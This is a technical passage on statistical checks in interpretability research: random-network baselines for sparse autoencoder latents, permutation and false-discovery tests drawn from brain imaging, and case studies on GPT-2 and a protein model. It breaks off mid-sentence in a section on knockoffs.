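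The labelling score also barely depends on the quality of the dictionary. For the one-billion-parameter model, the researchers trained very small SAEs, with twice as many latents as dimensions and four latents active per token. These reconstructed the activations much worse than the standard SAEs, but their labels scored about the same.

An average score over 100 latents can hide a minority that training produced. A dictionary for the largest model has about 262,000 latents. If 1% of them, about 2,600, represented something abstract, a typical sample of 100 would include only one. Heap and colleagues claim only that average scores don't show SAEs finding anything extra in trained networks, not that SAEs find nothing extra.

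### Word identity in random networks

The noise control explains most of this result. High scores require consistent input vectors, but they don't require learned layers. The control has all the learned weights, but the word "small" enters it as a different random vector each time, so nothing connects a latent's activations to the text. In the random networks, "small" always enters as the same vector, even though none of the layers are learned. Layers only add to the residual stream, so part of that vector remains after the last layer. An SAE can learn a latent for it, and a labelling model can easily describe a latent that responds to one word.

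The example latents from the largest model fit this explanation. In the network with random layers and learned embeddings, one latent at layer 12 responds to "small", one at layer 24 to "tasks", and one at layer 28 to the fragment "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and the surname "Dovlatov". In the step-0 network, a latent for "trainers" responds equally to tennis coaches, simulation equipment and running shoes. In the fully re-randomised network, a latent responds to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving" and "Tony Stark". These latents respond to a string of letters whatever it means. The trained network also has single-word latents, such as one for "Security" at layer 0, but one at layer 8 responds to "Development" and "Authority" in passages about economic development.

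Heap and colleagues measured this difference with the entropy of the activating tokens. Let p_t be token t's share of the latent's total activation in its top-activating examples. The entropy is

H = −Σ p_t log₂ p_t

in bits. A latent that responds to one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to four tokens has an entropy of 2.

In the trained network, entropy rises from layer to layer, as it should if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random networks it is generally lower and doesn't rise with depth. The noise control has high entropy at every layer because its latents respond to unrelated tokens, so high entropy alone isn't a sign of abstraction. The combination of entropy and labelling score is more informative:

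| Version | Entropy | Labelling score |
|---|---|---|
| Noise control | High | Low |
| Random networks | Mostly low | High when entropy is low, falling as entropy rises |
| Trained network | Low to high | Some latents are high on both |

Latents that respond to many different tokens and still have an accurate label are characteristic of the trained network, so they are the most likely to reflect something the model learned.

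The measure counts tokens instead of words, which is a weakness for dashboards. A latent that responds equally to "Dashboard", "dashboard" and the same two with a leading space has an entropy of 2 bits, although any reader would call it a latent for one word. Grouping the spellings before computing the entropy would fix this.

Heap and colleagues also consider a more general explanation than word identity. Neural networks may represent more concepts than they have dimensions by having only a few active at a time, which is called superposition. Suppose the input to a layer is x = Dz plus noise, where z is a long list of mostly inactive concepts and D holds their directions. Multiplying x by any weight matrix W gives WDz plus transformed noise, which has the same form with new directions. A random matrix therefore preserves this structure, and an SAE can find it in the output.

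Random layers may also create such structure. In a second experiment, the researchers passed synthetic data through a small random network and trained SAEs on its outputs. A few active latents could describe the outputs almost as well when the inputs were Gaussian noise as when they contained real sparse concepts. The researchers leave open whether preserving or creating structure matters more in Pythia. The noise control's activations also pass through many layers, but its labels still fail, which suggests that created structure isn't enough for good labels.

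### Logit weights in random networks

None of these scores involves top tokens, and a random network's top tokens would depend on its architecture. Pythia has separate matrices for input and output tokens. If both are random, a latent for "small" has a decoder direction close to that word's input vector, but multiplying it by the unrelated output matrix should produce top tokens that have nothing to do with "small", as with the frozen decoders in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*.

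Gemma 2 uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, so the text that activates a latent and the latent's top tokens would agree even without training. Their agreement is much better evidence in a model with separate matrices. For latent 20156, the "dashboard" latent in an early layer of Gemma 2, a random network could reproduce almost everything on the page except the near matches, because random vectors for "dashboard" and " DASH" would be similar only by chance.

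### Measures that tell the networks apart

Other measures separate trained from random networks more clearly. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs with about 16,000 latents on layer 10 of Pythia-1B and of its step-0 version.

| Measure | What it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Whether a few latents identify a concept, such as a profession | Trained clearly better |
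| Spurious correlation removal | Whether removing a few latents cures a classifier of a bias | Trained clearly better |
| Reconstruction | How well the SAE preserves the model's predictions | Trained clearly better |
| Auto-interpretability | Whether a label predicts which passages activate the latent | Trained slightly better |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether removing a concept's latents affects only that concept | Random better |

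The second test starts with a classifier for professions, trained on biographies in which all the professors are men and all the nurses are women. Removing the latents related to gender should make the classifier more accurate on biographies without this bias. This works only if the SAE represents gender and profession separately.

The slight difference in auto-interpretability roughly agrees with the Pythia result. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that any disagreement may be partly because they scored whole passages instead of marked tokens, but this is unlikely to explain much, since Heap and colleagues tried both methods and found similar scores for trained and random networks with each.

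The last row is harder to explain. Targeted probe perturbation starts with a linear probe for each of several classes, such as dentists and attorneys. It removes the latents most relevant to one class and measures how much accuracy falls for that class compared with the others. Karvonen and colleagues warn against comparing these scores across models, because probes on the random network start from a much lower accuracy. The warning is sensible, but a lower starting point leaves less room to fall, which would tend to reduce the random network's score. One possible explanation is that the random network's latents mostly respond to single words. If a probe recognises dentists by words such as "dental", removing the latents for those words would lower that probe's accuracy and hardly affect the others, so a dictionary would score higher for being simple.

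A random network keeps a lot of information, even in tests where the trained network does better. Probes that used the whole residual stream were 94% accurate on the trained model and 84% on the random one. The tasks include recognising languages, product categories and news topics, for which knowing the words in a text is often enough. That 84% would look impressive in a study that compared it only with guessing.

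Two earlier comparisons also favoured trained networks. Bricken and colleagues found that labelling scores separated a trained one-layer model well from a shuffled one, even though the shuffled model still had latents for single words. This is consistent with the Pythia results, where random networks scored lowest in small models. Karvonen and others studied transformers trained on chess games and found that SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from them than from random networks. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is special because its concepts are rare and correspond to particular words, while a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare.

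Individual words often reveal a topic or profession. The position on a chessboard depends on every move so far, so no single token contains it and a network has to compute it. A random network is therefore a harder baseline to beat for concepts that individual words reveal than for concepts that a network has to compute.

*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for concepts in the individual numbers of the activation vector, without an SAE. It compared each trained model with one randomly initialised copy and found a large difference between the two in newer models.

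| Model | Score, trained | Score, random | Concepts found in the random copy, of 175 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.801 | 0.608 | 0 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.763 | 0.603 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.844 | 0.679 | 11 |

A concept counted as found if its score was at least 0.75, where 0.5 is chance. The paper attributes the random copies' scores above 0.5 to similarity between input vectors, which the random layers partly preserve. A separate search without predefined concepts returned only one result in 600 attempts on the random copies, a group of tokens including "widely", "itched" and "EqualTo". Requiring a latent's tokens to be related, not just predictable, excludes most results from a random network.

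The geometry of the dictionary also differs. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) compares two dictionaries that EleutherAI trained in the same way, one on the small language model SmolLM2-135M and one on a randomly initialised copy. It measures how unevenly each dictionary's directions are spread over the space. The random copy's values were between 1.004 and 1.007, almost at the floor, and the trained model's were higher at all ten layers. The layers of one network aren't independent, so the ten layers count as a single comparison.

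### A formal test with re-initialised networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison into a significance test. A researcher computes a measure of success on the trained network, such as a probe's accuracy, then repeats the analysis on many networks with new random weights. The researcher then calculates a p-value with the same formula as in a permutation test, counting each random network as one shuffle.

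A test with few random networks can miss real effects. With 20, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so a result is significant at the 5% level only if the trained network beats all of them. Suppose a random network has a 3% chance of matching the trained one. This should count as significant, but there is a 46% chance that at least one of the 20 will match it and the test will miss the effect. A non-significant result with 20 networks is therefore weak evidence that training made no difference. With 100 networks, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0099, and the test would miss the same effect about 18% of the time.

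The revised paper uses 100 random networks in three experiments, which is still too few for a strict correction across layers. BERT has 12 layers, so the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/12, or 0.0042, and reaching it would take 239 random networks.

The first experiment trained probes to recognise positive and negative film reviews from BERT's average activation over a text. Probes on every layer of the trained network did much better than guessing, but at no layer did they do significantly better than probes on the re-initialised networks. At the 5% level, this means at each layer at least five of the 100 random networks matched the trained one. However, the trained network's advantage grew in the later layers.

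This result probably reflects the size of the experiment as much as it reflects BERT. Each probe had 768 inputs but only about 900 training texts, which may have lowered the accuracy on every network. In *SAEBench*, where each probe had 4,000 training examples, the trained model was ten percentage points ahead, although the model and the tasks were different.

In the second experiment, probes identified the part of speech of each word in 500 sentences. Accuracy was highest in BERT's middle layers, and only those layers were significantly better than the random networks. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech. A probe can learn that "the" is a determiner from any vector that consistently represents "the", and random layers preserve enough of that vector for the probe to use. The paper makes this point too, and focuses on how much the trained network outperforms the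 random ones.

The third experiment tested whether the smaller Pythia-160M represents geography. Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the model's activations on their names. Here the random networks kept the learned embeddings, and only the layers were random. The results are given as R², the share of the variation in location that a probe explains:

| Activations | R² |
|---|---|
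| Learned embeddings, before any layer | about 0.45 |
| Last layer, with random layers | about 0.38 |

These two numbers are consistent, since random layers partly scramble the information in the embeddings. But they complicate the paper's conclusion that the model learns to represent space beyond what is in the embeddings. That conclusion is based on the last layers of the trained model scoring about 25 standard deviations above the random baseline, which has fallen to 0.38 by that depth. A network whose layers passed the embeddings on unchanged would score 0.45 and also beat that baseline easily. The trained model has to beat 0.45 as well to show that its layers add geographical knowledge.

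The 25 standard deviations also don't measure the size of the effect, because the standard deviation here is the variation among random networks, which can be tiny when they all have the same embeddings. The third experiment's best-supported finding is that much of the geography was in the embeddings from the start.

### Which claims this comparison can test

A high score on a random network may reflect real structure in the input rather than a false positive. Heap and colleagues point out that a random network still preserves or amplifies the structure of its input, and an SAE may describe this correctly. The label "the word tasks" is accurate if the latent responds to that word, even in an untrained network. It becomes an error only when a researcher presents it as something the model learned.

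This reply is right, and it limits what the comparison can establish. If a random network produces latents just like the one under study, the latent's existence isn't evidence of learning, but the trained model may still use it. For example, a model has to detect the word "dashboard" to answer questions about dashboards, and the latent that detects it can be essential even if an untrained network has a similar one.

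Different versions of this comparison test different claims. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists most of those below. The claim matched to each is inferred from what that version leaves intact.

| Claim | Comparison that can test it |
|---|---|
| Training produced the pattern | Networks in which all weights are random |
| The layers add something to the embeddings | Learned embeddings with random layers, and the embeddings alone |
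| One particular layer adds it | The trained network with only that layer re-randomised |
| The pattern belongs to individual numbers in the activation vector | The same activations after a random rotation |
| The pattern appeared late in training | Earlier checkpoints of the same model |
| The label predicts when the latent is active | New text; no random network needed |
| The latent changes what the model writes | An intervention |

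A p-value from random networks is less informative than a p-value from shuffled labels. A trained network differs from a random one in many ways, including the size of its weights, and any of these differences could make a result significant. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), a study that predicts human brain activity from language models, therefore calls its random networks a matched reference and not a permutation null. Comparing the trained network with them shows whether training improves the predictions beyond what the architecture, the tokens and the fitted probe provide.

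The choice of random weights also matters. On several measures, Heap and colleagues found that networks with re-randomised weights were closer to the trained model than the step-0 network was. They suspect the cause is weight size, which training had changed and re-randomising preserved. A researcher who used only step-0 networks could mistake an effect of larger weights for an effect of learned content.

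The comparison is also harder to run for SAEs. A probe takes seconds to train, but each random network needs its own SAE dictionary, so a test with 100 random networks means training 100 extra SAEs. A latent in the trained network's dictionary also has no counterpart in a random network's dictionary. Researchers can instead compare whole dictionaries, as with random directions and the labels in Shen's study. Suppose 20% of latents in the trained network's dictionary and 2% in the random network's have both high entropy and an accurate label. Then about 2/20, or 10%, of the trained network's latents with both properties are of a kind that appears without training the network. One random network's dictionary is enough for this rough estimate.

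### Several explanations that fit equally well

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a brain-imaging study whose false positives came from testing many locations without correction. The paper shows a similar case in a randomly initialised BERT, where some activation patterns correlate with the sentiment of film reviews at p < 0.05. A standard correction should remove these correlations, according to the paper, but it argues that interpretability has a deeper problem, which statisticians call non-identifiability. This problem arises when several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well, so neither more data of the same kind nor a stricter threshold can show which is correct.

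The paper gives an example of a network that receives an input X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, both copy X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. To test whether A alone explains the output, a researcher sets B to 0 and finds that the output still equals X. The same test succeeds for B alone and for both together. Preferring the smallest explanation leaves a tie between A and B because the two units play identical roles.

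A different experiment can settle the question. If the researcher sets A to 1 while X is 0, the output becomes 1. If only B mattered, the output would be 0, so that explanation is wrong. Setting B to 1 rules out "only A matters" in the same way, which leaves only the explanation that includes both units. The right experiments were obvious here, but finding them in a large network is an open problem.

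SAEs have a related difficulty, because the same activations can be written as sums of different sets of directions. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with synthetic data. When several true concepts lay in a small subspace, such as a plane, SAEs with different random starting points all found the subspace but divided it into different latents. Each SAE would have its own dashboards and labels for the same plane, and no significance test on one SAE's dashboards could show which division the network uses.

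How often this happens depends on the SAE's settings. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained SAEs from different starting points on up to a billion tokens and counted the latents that recurred.

| Active latents per token | Share of latents that recur |
|---|---|
| 64 | about 64% |
| 128 | about 56% |
| 256 | close to 0% |

Failure to recur doesn't prove non-identifiability, because one training run may have found a worse solution than another. This would be estimation error, which better training could reduce. The synthetic experiment is stronger evidence because its true concepts are known.

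The problem also affects some dashboard claims much more than others. A latent's logit weights follow from two known matrices, so its direct effect on each token has only one correct value. The problem has more effect on the claim that the latent is the model's own unit for a concept, because another dictionary might divide the same activations differently. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes the same distinction for interventions. The effect of changing a component is well defined, but a large effect doesn't mean that component is the only place where the model carries out the task.

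In real language models, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the stable latents carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable ones have little effect individually, and most respond to rare surface forms such as particular strings of letters. Latent 20156 resembles these because it is rare and responds to forms of a single word. Training a second dictionary on the same layer from a different starting point would show whether the latent recurs. This may not always be necessary, because *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* predicted which latents recur from six statistics of a single dictionary, with an AUROC of 0.87. Activation frequency alone gave 0.61, so rarity is only weak evidence that a latent won't recur.

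## Shuffled labels and false discovery control in searches for latents

Researchers often use a search to choose which latents' dashboards to open. For example, they collect prompts on which a model lied and prompts on which it told the truth, measure every latent's activation on both groups, and open the dashboards of the latents whose activations differ most. Even if no latent has anything to do with lying, one will rank first, and researchers will read its top tokens with lying in mind.

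The top latent in such a search can look impressive even when it is meaningless. A common effect size is Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. With 150 prompts in each group, a meaningless latent will typically have a d of about 0.1 in either direction. The largest d among 24,576 such latents will be about 0.5, which is conventionally considered a medium effect.

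Brain imaging researchers had the same problem twenty years earlier. A functional MRI scan tracks changes in blood oxygen in tens of thousands of small cubes of tissue, called voxels, and researchers test whether each voxel's signal differs between a task and rest.

### Sixteen voxels in a dead salmon

Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what the people were feeling. Of the 8,064 voxels they searched, 16 were significantly more active during the photographs than during rest. They used a threshold of p < 0.001 and ignored any group of fewer than three voxels, a common substitute at the time for a proper multiple-comparisons correction. When they controlled the family-wise error rate or the false discovery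 rate instead, no voxels were significant, even at a 25% limit.

At p < 0.001, chance alone should produce about eight significant voxels among 8,064. Finding sixteen is not surprising, because the usual processing blurs the image, so neighbouring voxels rise and fall together and false positives come in clumps. Requiring a minimum clump size therefore offers little protection.

Many researchers did use the uncorrected method. In the journal version of the study, Bennett and colleagues counted how many papers from 2008 corrected for multiple comparisons. In *NeuroImage*, a leading journal, 193 of 260 (74%) did, but only 9 of 42 did at one conference poster session.

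### The permutation test on the largest statistic

The Bonferroni rule would have cleared the salmon, but it is stricter than necessary when tests are correlated. Nichols and Holmes (2002), in *Nonparametric permutation tests for functional neuroimaging*, explain an alternative that brain imaging had adopted in the 1990s. For a search through latents, it works like this:

1. Compute a t-value for every latent, which is the difference between its average activations in the two groups divided by the standard error of that difference.
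2. Shuffle the labels among the prompts, and recompute every latent's t-value with the same shuffled labels.
3. Write down only the largest absolute t-value in the whole dictionary.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, say 999 times.
5. For each latent, count the shuffles whose largest value is at least as big as the latent's real one. Add 1 and divide by 1,000.

Suppose a latent has a t-value of 4.9, and the largest value reaches 4.9 in 12 of the 999 shuffles. The latent's p-value is 13/1,000, or 0.013, and it needs no further correction for the number of latents.

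The test works because, as *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement*, a paper on mapping nerve fibres, states, a set of tests contains at least one false positive if and only if its largest value passes the threshold. Controlling how often the largest value passes by chance therefore controls the family-wise error rate. No other value in the ranking would work. Brainder's *Why the maximum statistic?* (2017), a post on a brain imaging blog, explains that if the threshold came from the second-largest value, for example, the largest could still pass it by chance, and the calculation would not account for how often that happens.

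Using the same shuffle for every latent preserves the correlations between latents, so the threshold accounts for them. With 24,576 independent latents, the one-sided threshold is about 4.6 standard deviations. If the latents came in groups of ten identical copies, it would fall to about 4.1, while the Bonferroni threshold would stay at 4.6.

Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues (2014), in *Permutation inference for the general linear model*, warn that the statistic used in step 1 should have the same distribution everywhere in the image when there is no effect. Raw differences in activation don't meet this requirement, because one latent may typically reach 10 when active and another only 0.5. The latents with the largest activations would set the largest value in nearly every shuffle, and the weaker ones could never pass. Dividing by the standard error mostly fixes this.

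Shuffling labels doesn't make rarely active latents easier to detect. Suppose half of 300 prompts are deceptive and a latent is active on k prompts, all deceptive. The probability of this happening by chance is about 1 in 2^k, so the latent must be active on at least 19 prompts to pass a Bonferroni threshold for 24,576 latents, and on roughly as many to pass the largest-statistic test. A latent that perfectly detects a kind of deception found in only ten prompts would fail both tests. Writing more prompts of that kind would fix this.

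### How many shuffles

Because B shuffles can't give a p-value below 1/(B + 1), applying the Bonferroni rule to 24,576 latents at the 5% level requires

B + 1 ≥ 24,576/0.05 = 491,520

or 491,519 shuffles for every latent. The largest-statistic test could in principle reach 5% with 19. In practice, 999 is a better minimum, because 19 shuffles make the threshold very imprecise. With 999, an estimated p-value of 0.05 has a margin of error of about 0.014, and with 9,999 it is 0.004.

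Running half a million shuffles is practical if the activations are already on disk. Each shuffle requires multiplying a list of 300 labels by a table of 300 × 24,576 activations, and a modern graphics processor could finish them all in minutes. Needing this many shuffles becomes a problem when each one is slow, for example because it requires retraining a classifier, or when there are too few independent observations to shuffle in half a million different ways.

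Pooling the shuffled values of all latents assumes that all latents have the same distribution under the null. Winkler and colleagues call that assumption untenable and often invalid for voxels, and it is no safer for a dictionary in which some latents are active on most sentences and others on almost none. Pooling is tempting because a hundred shuffles of 24,576 latents give about 2.5 million values, enough for p-values as small as 0.0000004.

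### Which units may be shuffled

A permutation test is valid only if shuffling would leave the joint distribution of the data unchanged when the null is true. Winkler and colleagues call this exchangeability and describe it as the method's essential assumption. Successive scans of one brain violate it because each resembles the one before. According to the review *Multivoxel Pattern Analysis for fMRI Data*, researchers who compare groups of people in this situation treat the people as exchangeable, but not their scans.

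Tokens from the same document are correlated, like repeated scans of the same person. Suppose a researcher has 20 documents of 500 tokens each, ten of them deceptive. A latent for legal language will be active throughout any document about a lawsuit, so if two of the deceptive documents concern lawsuits and none of the others do, it will be more active on deceptive tokens. Shuffling the labels across all 10,000 tokens would make this difference look like overwhelming evidence. If a latent's activations on tokens from the same document have an average correlation of only 0.05, the variance of a document's average is 1 + 499 × 0.05, or about 26, times what it would be if the tokens were independent. A t-value of 5 calculated by treating the tokens as independent would therefore fall to about 1 after correcting for the correlation.

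The right shuffle depends on how the labels were assigned:

| Design | Valid shuffle |
|---|---|
| Each document has one label | Reassign labels among whole documents |
| Each document contains independent passages of both kinds | Reassign labels among the passages of each document |
| Each question has an honest and a deceptive answer | Swap the two labels within a pair |
| Prompts come from several templates or topics | Reassign labels among prompts with the same template or topic |

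Shuffling labels by whole document leaves fewer possible arrangements. Twenty documents, ten of them deceptive, allow 184,756 arrangements, so no p-value can be below about 0.000005. The Bonferroni threshold for 24,576 latents is about 0.000002, so no latent can pass it, however many shuffles are run. The largest-statistic test still works because it needs only a p-value of 0.05.

The last row of the table covers nuisance variables. Winkler and colleagues give the example of testing for a difference between men and women when age also affects the measurement. People of different ages are not exchangeable even if sex has no effect. For a numerical nuisance variable such as prompt length, they recommend the Freedman–Lane procedure, which predicts the measurements from the nuisance variable alone, shuffles the prediction errors, adds the prediction back, and recomputes the statistic. This keeps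 the effect of length in every shuffled dataset, so a latent can't pass the test merely because deceptive prompts are longer.

### What happened to cluster tests

Many brain imaging studies test clusters of voxels rather than single voxels. They mark all voxels that pass a lenient threshold, group adjacent ones into clusters, and ask whether a cluster is larger than chance would produce. For years, researchers used a formula to decide this. In *Cluster failure* (2016), Anders Eklund, Thomas Nichols and Hans Knutsson tested the formula on real scans of healthy people at rest. They divided the scans into arbitrary groups and analysed them as if the groups had been doing different things, so any significant difference was a false positive.

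According to *Cluster failure revisited* (Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols, 2018), the formulas for single voxels worked well, but those for clusters failed when the initial threshold was p = 0.01. The family-wise error rate could reach 50% or more instead of 5%. The cluster formulas assumed that the correlation between voxels falls off quickly with distance and is equally strong all over the brain, and neither is true. A permutation test makes neither assumption, and it kept the error rate to 5% in every comparison of two groups.

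Permutation tests sometimes failed when there was only one group. The one-group test randomly flips the signs of measurements, which is valid only if positive and negative errors are equally likely, and physiological noise made them unequal. The researchers eventually fixed the problem by cleaning the data and testing in both directions, though for one of the three datasets they had to retrain the cleaning software on that dataset. Flipping signs would be wrong for raw SAE activations, which are never negative, but it works for the difference in activation between two matched prompts because it is equivalent to swapping their labels.

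*Cluster failure* also exaggerated by implying that its findings affected all 40,000 published functional MRI studies, a number newspapers repeated. Nichols expressed regret for this in *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016) on the NISOx blog. He roughly estimated that 3,500 papers had used the cluster formula with the lenient threshold and another 13,000 had used no correction for multiple testing. The journal at first declined to publish an erratum, then agreed. Nichols also points out that an invalid p-value doesn't make a finding wrong, since a strong effect would survive a better test.

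The reply *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping* argues that cluster tests fail only with a lenient initial threshold, and that this was already well known. The two sides are close on the practical question, since Nichols also reports that the error rate was much lower at the stricter threshold of p = 0.001, though still almost always above 5%.

Finding fifty latents that differ between honest and deceptive prompts isn't necessarily stronger evidence than finding one. Latents that respond to similar text will pass or fail together, so the number found can be large by chance. The researcher can test for this by recording how many latents pass in each shuffle and comparing those counts with the number found using the real labels.

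The method behind *Cluster failure* is also easy to copy. A researcher can take 300 honest prompts, split them randomly in half, run the whole search, and repeat this 1,000 times with new splits. If the search controls the family-wise error rate at 5%, it should find at least one significant latent in about 50 of the runs, give or take 14. This check would catch a faulty formula or a bug, but not a confound such as prompt length, because random halves don't differ systematically in length.

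### Selecting and measuring on the same data

Correcting for multiple tests doesn't fix the bias from circular selection. In 2009, papers by Edward Vul and colleagues and by Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues criticised brain imaging studies for choosing voxels because they correlated with some trait and then reporting the correlation in those same voxels. Bennett and colleagues explain that multiple comparisons add voxels that don't belong in the results, while circular selection exaggerates the effect in the chosen voxels, because noise that strengthens a voxel's correlation also makes that voxel more likely to be chosen.

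The search exaggerates real effects too. Suppose a latent's true d is 0.3 and the search uses 150 prompts per group. To pass a threshold of 4.6 standard errors, the measured d must be at least 0.53, so whenever the search finds this latent, it will report an effect nearly twice the true size. The latent does differ between the groups, so a corrected search is still a fair way to show that an effect exists, but estimating its size requires new data.

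The usual solution is to search on one half of the prompts and measure on the other. Bennett and colleagues note that the search can then use a more lenient threshold, because the second half tests the candidates again. Only a few candidates reach that stage, so the correction for multiple comparisons is mild. If ten latents are tested on the second half, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.005 instead of 0.000002. The two halves need separate documents and templates, because otherwise chance patterns in the first half will reappear in the second.

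A dashboard can serve as a partial second sample because its examples usually come from a large general collection of text rather than the researcher's prompts. If a latent whose activation differs on deceptive prompts is also active on ordinary web text about fraud and forgery, that agreement is new evidence, which rereading its activations on the original prompts would not provide.

### A search through GPT-2's failures

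Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, ran a complete search of this kind with Holm's correction and then tried to disprove their own result. They used the name-completion task described earlier, in which one person gives another an object and GPT-2 small must supply the recipient's name. They generated 300 prompts from 29 names, eight places, eight objects and four sentence patterns. The model got 239 right and 61 wrong.

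For each of 24,576 latents at layer 8, they averaged the activations over the last three tokens of each prompt, so each observation was a prompt rather than a token. They then ran a t-test on each latent. They chose Holm's rule over the Benjamini–Hochberg rule because they intended to look up each surviving latent on Neuronpedia. After the correction, 146 latents were significant.

Latent 17491 was the strongest, with a d of 2.93. Given the group sizes, the best of 24,576 meaningless latents should reach about 0.6, so luck can't explain its score. The latent was active on 42 of the 61 failures and only 3 of the 239 successes. GPT-4o mini's label for it on Neuronpedia is "references to cryptographic keys and key management concepts".

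Those 45 prompts are exactly the ones in which the object is "the keys". GPT-2 small failed on 93% of them and on 7.5% of the others. Moghadasi and Ghaderi first thought a latent for cryptographic keys was responding to the wrong kind of key and disrupting the model's choice of name.

The top tokens on the dashboard suggest that the latent may just detect the word "key". The paper associates "stroke", "chain", "caps" and "binding" with cryptography, but they fit better as continuations of "key", as in "keystroke", "keychain", "keycaps" and "key binding". The label may reflect which sentences about keys are most common among the latent's top examples. In that case, the prompts didn't activate it by mistake.

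It is also unclear whether the model confused the names, because the scoring counts any first word other than the correct name as a failure. Even a sensible continuation such as "gave the keys to the driver" would count as one.

Three checks went against the original explanation. In one, the researchers removed latent 17491's contribution at every position and ran the 45 prompts again. If the latent had been causing the failures, the number of correct answers should have risen, but it fell from three to two. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) examines whether search scores predict the effects of an intervention.

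The next check compared latents with the raw activations. A classifier that used the 768 numbers of the residual stream predicted failures with an AUROC of 0.929, and one that used the 100 highest-ranked latents reached 0.927. The ranking seems to have used all 300 prompts, including those later used to test the classifier. Such circular selection favours the latents, but they still did no better than the raw activations.

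Finally, they generated four more sets of prompts. The model failed on at least 75% of the "keys" prompts in every set, but latent 17491 came first only in the original one. The search results were still fairly consistent, since the top latents in the new sets were 7536 (twice), 10960 and 19149, all from the original top five. The original top ten all had values of d between 2.66 and 2.93, so many latents detect "the keys" about equally well, and small changes in the prompts alter their order.

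The 146 significant latents are therefore much weaker evidence than their number suggests. Without the "keys" prompts, only five remained significant, although part of the drop is due to having just 19 failures left. Latent 10036 was more active on successes, and its label about granting or offering something fits sentences in which one person gives something to another. It was also no longer significant after correction once the "keys" prompts were removed.

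A stricter correction would not have prevented the misreading, because the difference between the two groups of prompts is real. If the claim is about why the model fails, the sample should be counted in objects rather than prompts, and there are only eight objects, one of which causes nearly all the failures. A latent that responds to one object has a one in eight chance of matching that one by luck, and a dictionary this large probably has a latent for most of them. The extra sets of prompts don't help, since they reuse the same eight objects. Shuffling the outcomes only among prompts with the same object would have removed latent 17491's advantage from the start.

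### A hundred shuffles for 10,240 latents

Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026) shuffled labels on a much larger scale in *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*. They studied ESM-2, a model that reads proteins as sequences of amino acids, using a dictionary of 10,240 latents for each of three layers. They wanted to know whether a protein's shape around an amino acid predicts where a latent is active.

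For each latent, they trained a classifier on 44 measurements, mostly of the protein's local shape, such as how sharply the chain bends. They scored it by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the share of predicted positions that are correct, averaged over decision thresholds. Latents are active on about 1% of positions, so random guessing scores about 0.01. To get a p-value, they shuffled each latent's active positions within each protein 100 times and scored the classifier's predictions against the shuffled positions. They then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg rule across the 10,240 latents at a false discovery rate of 5%.

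With 100 shuffles, no p-value can be below 1/101, or 0.0099. The rule accepts a p-value of that size only if at least 2,028 latents have it:

0.0099 ≤ 0.05 × i/10,240, so i ≥ 2,028

A search with these settings would have found nothing if only a thousand latents had been related to shape, however strongly. This limitation made no difference in this study because 84% to 94% of latents passed, depending on the layer. The Bonferroni rule would have required 204,799 shuffles. The statistical tests took about 14 hours per layer with 100 shuffles, so at that rate they would have taken about three years per layer.

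Almost universal significance is not very informative, and the researchers are open about this. They report how well shape predicted the latents' activity on 10,000 new proteins:

| Layer | Latents with a significant link to shape | Of these, score below 0.3 | Score above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84% | 95% | 1.6% |
| 4 | 93% | 82% | 6.1% |
| 6 | 94% | 92% | 1.6% |

Labeling a latent "geometric" on a dashboard because it passed the test would usually describe a weak tendency, so Setlur and colleagues focus on latents with scores above 0.3.

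The shuffling test may also give too many false positives. Each measurement covers a window of 21 positions, so neighbouring amino acids have similar measurements, and a latent is often active on several neighbours in a row. Moving each active position separately breaks up these runs and makes the shuffled scores less variable than they should be. Sliding the whole pattern along the protein by a random distance would keep the runs together. The same applies to latents that are active over whole phrases of text.

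Another weakness was that the researchers' classifiers had learned from the real positions, which could give the real data an unfair advantage over the shuffled data. Retraining every classifier after every shuffle was impractical, so they did it for one layer, and the number of significant latents fell by only about 0.3%. The researchers also recommend more shuffles in future work.

The largest-statistic test would have avoided the limit on p-values, but it would have needed two changes. The scores would first need a common scale, because a score of 0.05 is remarkable for a latent active on 1% of positions but ordinary for one active on 5%. The shuffles would also need to be coordinated across latents to preserve the correlations between them, because each latent has its own selection of proteins.

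### Knockoffs

Another method controls the false discovery rate without computing p-values, so it isn't constrained by a lower limit on them. It gives each latent a fake counterpart, called a knockoff, and checks which of the two is more useful to a classifier. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* applies this method to sentiment in film reviews.

1. From a dictionary of 32,768 latents for layer 3 of Pythia-70M, keep the 512 with the highest average activation on 4,096 sentences from film reviews.
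2. Generate a knockoff for each one. This is a list of made-up activations that has the same correlations with the other latents as the original does. The procedure doesn't look at whether the reviews are positive or negative.
3. Train a classifier to predict the sentiment from all 1,024 lists at once, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights towards zero.
4. For each latent j, subtract the size of the knockoff's weight from the size of the latent's own weight: W_j = |β_j| − |β̃_j|.
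5. Find the smallest threshold t for which

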